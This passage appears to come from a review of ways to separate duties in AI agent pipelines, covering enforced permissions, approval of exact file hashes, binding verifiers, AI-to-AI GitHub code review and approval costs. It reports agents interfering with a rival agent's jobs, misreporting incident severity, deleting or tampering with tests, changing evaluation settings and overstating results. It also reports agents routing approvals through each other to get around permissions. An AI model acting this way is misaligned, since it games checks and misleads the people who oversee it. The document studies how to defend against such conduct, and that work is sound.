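Enforcement has a much larger effect. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test in which the rate of unauthorized tool calls was 48.5% to 68.5% when only a prompt restricted the agents. The rate was 4.0% to 37.0% when the prompt listed the permitted tools, and zero when the system hid the other tools. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, also apply enforcement to messages between agents, checking each message against its sender's role before it enters the shared conversation.

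An agent's permissions are often wider than its assignment. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) had two agents prepare separate releases on a shared build system. Each could cancel the other's jobs but was assigned only its own. No agent interfered with the other when its list of possible actions left that option out, even though the tool was still available. With the option listed, the agents in competition and the benefit of interfering stated in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so in none of 100 runs. At least for the older models, good behaviour under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour under another.

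In a second setting, where the agents handled security incidents, an enforced limit blocked every such action. Avoidable missed deadlines fell from 14 or 15 in 40 runs to at most one. But an agent could still delay the other by misreporting the severity of its own incident, because the limit controlled only which incident an agent could change, not whether the change was honest.

### Approval of the exact bytes

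*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness whose staged builds never let the same party write a program and run it. A writer edits the files, a gate approves a particular version, and an executor runs only that version. The approval specifies a hash, a short fingerprint that the system computes from every byte of the files. If the shop's proposer obtained approval for the paging edit and then added the answer key, the fingerprint would no longer match and the program would not run. Only a human can approve build scripts.

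Agents may still write small tools for themselves, but the harness admits a tool only if it needs no permission that the agent lacks. An agent can pass some of its permissions to helpers but can't grant itself any. Computer-checked proofs cover many of these rules individually, but not the whole system working together, and Eisenach and colleagues state that none of the proofs shows that a patch is correct.

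The L3M evaluation used Claude Opus 5 on 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each, to measure how much the restrictions reduced success. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 59.5% of the tasks at least once with its permission checks turned off. L3M solved 41.7% when agents could run general commands without review, and 27.0% when they could use only actions that the system could undo or had limited in advance. Some of the gap to Claude Code comes from an untuned harness. The drop from 41.7% to 27.0% is a fairer estimate of the restriction's effect because it compares two versions of L3M.

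Adding a second model to review each general command left the success rate about the same, at 40.5% and 43.2% in two versions, but roughly doubled the number of model calls per successful attempt, from 53 to between 101 and 107. About 90% of the reviewed commands received a final verdict of "safe", and 2.4% ended in a disagreement that a person would have to settle. The experiment counted solved tasks but not harmful commands stopped, so it does not show whether the review improved safety.

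### Verdicts that the author must obey

A separate checker achieves little if the component that produced the work can ignore its verdict. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) requires the verdict to come from a different component and the controlling program to enforce it. Each checker examines one level of the specification, so a rejection shows where the fault arose. The system limits retries and, when they run out, reports which level failed instead of giving its best guess.

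The pilot used a small Llama model and five questions that each required facts from four documents. Without checks, the agent answered none of them and kept searching until it hit a limit. With binding automatic checks, it answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. The second pass through the questions reproduced the first exactly, so the result amounts to four correct answers out of five. The checked version also refused to repeat an identical action, and that alone may have stopped it from searching until the limit.

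Binding verdicts also give a poor judge more power. In another version, the same Llama model judged the agent's plans and rejected all five, mostly because they couldn't guarantee what a search would find, which no plan can do. The system fell back to working without a plan, which happened to work better on these questions.

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) use an ordinary program with fixed rules, not a model, to decide whether work passes. Six model roles first break the work into claims, write the requirements, challenge them, propose checks, run them and review the evidence. The role that writes the final requirements is given the task but not the finished work or its author's account of it, so the work's author can't lower the standard. A check that crashes never counts as evidence of success.

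On 36 command-line tasks with both passing and failing attempts, this verifier ranked a passing attempt first in 30. The same model did so in 24 when it only scored each attempt. This comparison may overstate the verifier's advantage, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed, and the verifier's few fixed grades are likely to produce more ties. An agent that could use the verifier during its work solved 73 of 87 tasks, compared with 63 without it, but took about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues did not give the agent without the verifier the same extra time.

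Models still influence the verdict by choosing the requirements and judging the evidence. In two of the six failures, the verifier passed faulty work because it had based its requirements on files the author left behind. In another two, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only attempt that passed. The limits on each role's tools were also weaker in the experiments than the design suggests, because the software used there set them only in prompts.

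### Security against usefulness

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured both sides of the trade-off for agents that can run commands and change files. A planner proposes an action, a gate approves or rejects it, an executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is a program with fixed rules, and each approval covers exact bytes and can be used only once. The final version adds an operating-system sandbox that restricts where the agent can write.

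| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple text rules | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and the sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |
| Prompt only, Claude Opus 5 | 89.8% | 3.3% |
| Prompt only, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.9% | 0% |
| Prompt only, GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 0% |

The first four rows are based on 54 harmless tasks and, in nearly all cases, 117 attacks. The prompt-only rows are based on 30 harmless tasks and 59 attacks, so the comparison between the two groups is rough.

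It also depends on how Jing counted requests for approval. The prompt included an instruction to seek approval before any dangerous action, but the headline figures count such a request as if the model had taken the action, on the assumption that an unattended agent might approve its own request. A model that followed the instruction could count as having let the attack through. With a person present to refuse, the prompt-only rates might be much lower. The figures describe agents working alone, as they usually do in an automated repair loop.

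Much of the protection came from the sandbox rather than the division into roles. The 7.7% success rate comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. In real runs, 5 of 66 attacks (7.6%) had an effect, but the model had predicted none of those five. Checking the exact bytes just before execution raised the share of attacks on the approval process that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, but did not change the success rates in the table.

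The 11.1% is six tasks out of 54, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 22%. All six failed because the gate allowed writing in places that the sandbox did not, so a developer could probably avoid some of these failures by aligning the two. The gate itself used no tokens, whereas asking a model cost an average of $0.22 per decision. By running the tests, Jing also found four defects that had not turned up in a design review. One was a log that lost 31% of its entries when eight processes wrote to it at once. A pipeline that diagnoses failures from such logs would have incomplete evidence.

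### When agents approve one another

Jing quotes *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a blog post by the security company Kovrr, which objects that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other." If one agent may draft a payment, another may validate it and a third may submit validated payments, the three together can make payments, although nobody gave any of them that authority. In a repair pipeline, a proposer might likewise persuade a reviewing agent to approve its edit. Jing left collusion between agents out of the tests, so the 7.7% doesn't account for this risk.

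One simple response is to bar authors from approving their own work. *ContextNest* (2026) enforces this rule in the interface that every program must use to change a document's status, much as code-hosting platforms can for merges. But the rule only checks whether the author and approver have different identities, and an agent may be able to use an identity other than its own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that get around a missing permission by asking an agent that has it to act for them, or by starting a new agent to do so. L3M prevents the second workaround by limiting what an agent can pass to its helpers. To prevent the first, Kovrr proposes that no chain of delegation should lead from an identity that proposes changes to one that approves them.

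According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that follows. If the proposer writes the summary the reviewer relies on, the approval fails the second condition, even when the reviewer is honest and independent.

The strongest safeguard is a gate that applies a fixed rule, such as Self-Harness's rule on pass counts, because no argument can change its result. This works only where a calculation can settle the question. Where a model has to decide, enforced permissions stop an agent from using authority it wasn't given, but an authorized reviewer may still make the same mistakes as the author.

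### From permissions to unjustified changes

Permissions protect the grading script and the approval process, but they don't stop a worthless edit that follows every rule. The shop's answer-key edit could come from an authorized proposer, pass the forty questions, receive a valid approval and run exactly as approved. Kanchi's incident queue had the same limitation.

The sepsis teams suggest a different risk, that a diagnoser, a proposer and a gate could each do their own job well while none of them checks the combined effect of the accepted changes. This happens when Self-Harness merges several edits without testing them together. Making one component responsible for testing the combined changes seems sensible. However, Srinivasan and colleagues divided work by module, not into diagnosis, modification and acceptance, so we can only guess whether responsibility would disappear in the same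 way in a repair pipeline.

Agent-as-a-Verifier provides the only case here that resembles overfitting. An agent had to write a faster program for a standard matrix calculation. The benchmark checked the program's answers on just one matrix of each size, ignored its answers in the speed test, and gave it full marks. The verifier worked from the written requirement, tried 4,083 inputs and found a valid one on which the program gave a wrong answer. The agent had seen a similar failure in its own testing and kept the code. This is only one program, and the input that exposed the error contained extremely large numbers.

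None of these experiments measured false commits over repeated rounds of repair, or compared gains at the gate with gains on final test data. A researcher could test what enforcement adds by running the same repair loop three times: once with the proposer free to edit the grading script, once with a prompt forbidding edits to the script, and once with a technical lock on it. If the prompt and the lock led to equally few false commits, the lock would mainly protect against a proposer that stops following its prompt.

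## Observation of real projects and organizations

On GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, a proposed change is called a pull request. Reviewers comment on it, approve it or ask for changes, and someone then merges it into the project. AI products now write and review pull requests in public projects, so researchers can count how often the author and the reviewer are different products.

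In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for the work of coding agents. They counted a pull request as an agent's only if it contained the product's standard text or came from an account that the vendor controls. A branch name beginning with "codex/" was not enough, because anyone can use that prefix. This rule excluded 38% of about 4.6 million candidates and left 2.83 million pull requests.

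AI products reviewed 248,641 of these pull requests, or 8.8%. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that had both kinds of review. The practice is new. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found fewer than 100 such pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 and about 80,000 in the third.

The pattern depends heavily on the product. GitHub's own Copilot accounts for 80% of the same-product reviews.

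| Product that wrote the change | Reviewed by the same product | Reviewed by another product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 |
| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 |

The counts are minimums, because some agents leave no signature. The 8.8% share is less certain, because an AI may have reviewed some of the other pull requests without leaving a trace. It has probably risen since then, because GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews in August to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent.

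Product boundaries don't match any of the five kinds of separation exactly. Two products may run on the same model, and one product may use different models for writing and reviewing. Knowing whether the writing and the review used the same product is therefore not enough to tell whether they used the same model.

### What followed from the reviews

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb recorded what the reviewers wrote and how quickly they responded. They did not track whether the author fixed anything, whether anyone merged the change or whether the team later had to undo it.

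*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports that developers accepted only a minority of the suggestions from CodeRabbit, a product that only reviews code. In other work on agent-written pull requests, developers adopted AI reviewers' suggestions far less often than those of human reviewers. But a low adoption rate doesn't show how good the reviews are, since developers may ignore a suggestion because it is wrong or trivial, or because they are in a hurry.

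Comment counts are also an unreliable guide to whether reviewers are lenient toward their own product. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q each left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on changes their own product had written than on other products' changes. Codex left about the same number on both. The higher averages are weak evidence against leniency because they came mostly from a small number of pull requests with very many comments, and the two groups of changes may differ in size, language and project. CodeRabbit's comments also varied with the agent that wrote the change. It labelled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's changes as suggestions to restructure working code, compared with 10.5% for Copilot's. The agents' code, the projects that use them or the reviewer could explain this difference.

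Adding the later history of each pull request would still not show whether review improved the code. Suppose a team requests an AI review for its hundred riskiest changes and skips it for a hundred routine ones. Without review, twenty of the risky changes would fail, and review reduces that to fifteen. If five of the routine changes fail, the reviewed changes fail three times as often as the others, even though review prevented five failures. The bias can also make review look better than it is. A careful team may turn on AI review and also write better tests, and improvements due to the tests would then be attributed to the review.

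The records also leave out human reviews, so a person may have caught the faults in a pull request that seems to have had only an AI reviewer. A convincing study would randomly assign AI review to some of a project's agent-written changes and compare how many changes in each group later caused faults. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also suggest planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author with reviewers that don't, much as Song did with short pieces of code.

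### What Copilot may approve and merge

GitHub's default rules separate Copilot's coding agent from the acceptance decision. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent can push changes to only one branch and never directly to the project's default branch. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that, only in projects that require approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change can't supply one, so another reviewer must. The approval rule treats the person who gave the instructions as a kind of author and resembles the maker-checker rule in banks.

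By default, a person must review changes by GitHub's Copilot coding agent before the project's automatic workflows run on them. These workflows run the tests but may also have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub lets administrators remove the review requirement because waiting for a person delays the test results (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

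Copilot's review feature is separate from its coding agent and normally leaves comments that don't count as approval. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let it give approvals that do count, though this option is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). An approval lapses if anyone pushes new commits, so it covers a particular version of the code, as approvals do in L3M. The announcement makes no exception for pull requests that Copilot's coding agent wrote.

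Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* states that the coding agent does not automatically merge its work, and that this leaves the final decision to a human. But GitHub now offers Agent Merge. Once a user turns it on in the Copilot app, Copilot reads the pull request, fixes whatever is blocking it and merges it as soon as the project's rules allow. The user still authorizes the merge, but may do so before the final version of the code exists.

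With both options on, Copilot could apparently work out why a test failed, change the code, approve the new version and merge it, though the project's required tests would still apply. GitHub advises developers to use Copilot's reviews to supplement human review, not replace it, because Copilot misses some problems and reports others that don't exist.

According to GitHub, Copilot reviews a pull request using the project's review instructions from the branch under review, so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. This further weakens the separation, because an author could add an instruction to ignore a certain kind of fault and submit the faulty code in the same pull request. GitHub also warns people to look closely at any change to the workflow files, for a similar reason. An administrator who allows Copilot to approve changes can limit which files it may approve,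 and it seems sensible to exclude the review instructions, the tests and the workflows.

### The argument for independent evidence

GitHub's required tests are a safeguard only if they are good tests, and a coding agent may have written them as well as the code. Sion and April argue that when one agent writes the program, writes the tests, chooses the expected answers and reports success, a passing result is no longer independent evidence. They would treat the builder's tests as aids to development, but never as sufficient grounds for release.

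In Sion and April's framework, a person first approves a Verification Contract, which lists what the program must demonstrate before release. For a payment service, one entry might be that retrying a payment never charges the customer twice. A verifier then writes tests from the specification without seeing the program, and those tests are final. Next, it reads the program and adds more tests, including some to catch small faults deliberately introduced into the code. It reports which requirements it verified, which the program violated and which it could not check, and a person decides whether to release the program. They think people can't keep up with all the code that agents write but can keep up with the contract, because its length depends on the number of requirements.

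They cite two benchmarks as evidence that agents will exploit tests. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues gave agents visible tests but withheld others that combined several features. Frontier agents passed nearly all the visible tests but still failed hidden ones, and the gap grew as programs got larger. Some failures came from unfinished features, but some programs had memorized the test inputs.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong et al., 2025) altered coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the specification. No program that followed the specification could pass, so every pass revealed a shortcut. These shortcuts included deleting tests and redefining basic operations in the programming language. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. The tasks are artificial because they force an agent to violate either the tests or the specification. The results show that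 agents tamper with tests, but not how often they do so when an honest solution exists. Outside such benchmarks, OpenAI has reported that some of its own agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026.

Sion and April found neither cheating nor overfitting in their own experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services five times each, and every finished program passed the hidden tests. The agent's tests were weaker than its code. Sion and April measured this with 46 faulty versions of the services, each with one planted fault that the visible tests missed. Models from two other companies had written two of the services and their faults.

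| Who wrote the tests | What they had | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, visible tests and program | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh session | Specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh session | Specification and program | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh session | Specification first, then program | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, fresh session | Specification first, then program | 85.1% |

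In one service, each payment came with a key that prevented a retry from charging twice, and the specification tied the key to the user. The builder implemented this correctly in every run but never tested it. When a planted fault tied the key to the login session instead, all the builder's tests still passed. Across this fault and a similar one, the two-phase verifier succeeded in six of ten attempts.

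The difference between the builder and the two-phase verifier is statistically solid, but the fresh session may not be the only cause. Unlike the builder, the two-phase verifier also used about 126,000 additional tokens on testing and learned in the second phase which small faults its tests had missed. A fairer comparison would let the builder put the same effort into more tests in its original session. The improvement came from two of the three services. On the third, the builder's tests did as well as the two-phase verifier's.

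GPT-5.5, the other company's model, did worse than the builder's own model in the same role, and no better than the builder itself. It may just be a weaker tester, and it used little more than half as many tokens as Sonnet in the two-phase version. As in Song's reviews, using a different model did not automatically improve the checking.

The independent tests also needed checking. The fault in the experiment's test runner, which caused many of the false alarms, was found because a builder left its program unchanged and replied that the failures came from how the runner called the tests. Sion and April conclude that the person who decides on release should see which tests the builder disputes and why, instead of a single verdict. This is good advice, although an agent with a faulty program might dispute the tests just as persuasively.

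### When outsiders judge agents' work

Agents also report on their own results, and a gate that relied on those reports could accept changes with little real benefit. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

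In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents work on two research questions whose original authors had not yet published their answers. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors then judged the results and rejected both.

In both cases, the judges had knowledge that the agents lacked. Epoch AI could compare the models' methods with a known human one, and the original authors had worked on the same questions. An AI judge given only the agent's write-up would have had neither advantage. So these cases support independent judgement, but they don't show that a second model in a fresh session would have judged correctly. They are also few, and open-ended research is harder to assess than a repair with a clear test. For an edit to the invented shop's agent, the gate can count correct answers without using the proposer's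 account.

### What separate approval costs

Companies had to decide how much approval a software change needs long before agents wrote any code. DORA, a research programme now run with Google Cloud, has studied this by surveying people who build and operate software. Its *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals, including almost 1,000 who answered that year. Respondents described how their teams worked and how well they delivered software, and the researchers looked for practices associated with better results.

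DORA compares external approval, in which a senior manager or a board outside the team must authorize each change, with peer review, in which a colleague checks the change during development. It found that external approval was associated with slower delivery, and found no evidence that a more formal external process was associated with fewer failed changes. The data also supported a possible explanation for worse results, which is that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches of changes less often, and larger batches are more likely to cause problems.

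In *Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book by members of the same group, Forsgren, Humble and Kim judged external approval more harshly, calling it worse than having no approval process at all. They reported that it was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, and had no correlation with the failure rate. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book.

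A survey cannot support a conclusion that strong. DORA observes that organizations often respond to failures by adding approvals. If so, teams with unreliable software will tend to have more approvals, and a useful approval process could look useless or harmful. Respondents also judged their own teams, and some may not have known their failure rates accurately.

DORA's advice is compatible with separating duties. It recommends peer review because this meets the requirement that someone other than the author approve each change, and it also recommends automatic tests to catch faults early. It objects to approvers who are too far from the work to understand the change. An AI checker without the specification has the same problem, even if it is independent.

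The delay matters much less for an automatic gate. GitHub says that Copilot usually finishes a review in under 30 seconds, and among the pull requests with usable times in Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, the first AI review typically came within five minutes. Both are much faster than a board that meets once a week. But an automatic gate has other drawbacks that DORA's survey did not measure, such as the tokens each check uses and the correct changes it blocks. DORA's failure rate also counts only changes that cause trouble in use, so it would not include a harmless but useless edit that a strict statistical gate would reject.

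The finding about large batches may carry over better. Late in a run under REUSE, a change can need dozens of wins on fresh questions, so a developer with few questions left might combine five edits into one test. That saves questions, but if the combined version fails, the developer can't tell which edit was at fault. If it passes, one good edit may explain the result while the other four are useless. DORA also advises against giving every change the same scrutiny, and a developer could follow that advice by saving the strict test for edits that affect many tasks or are hard to undo.
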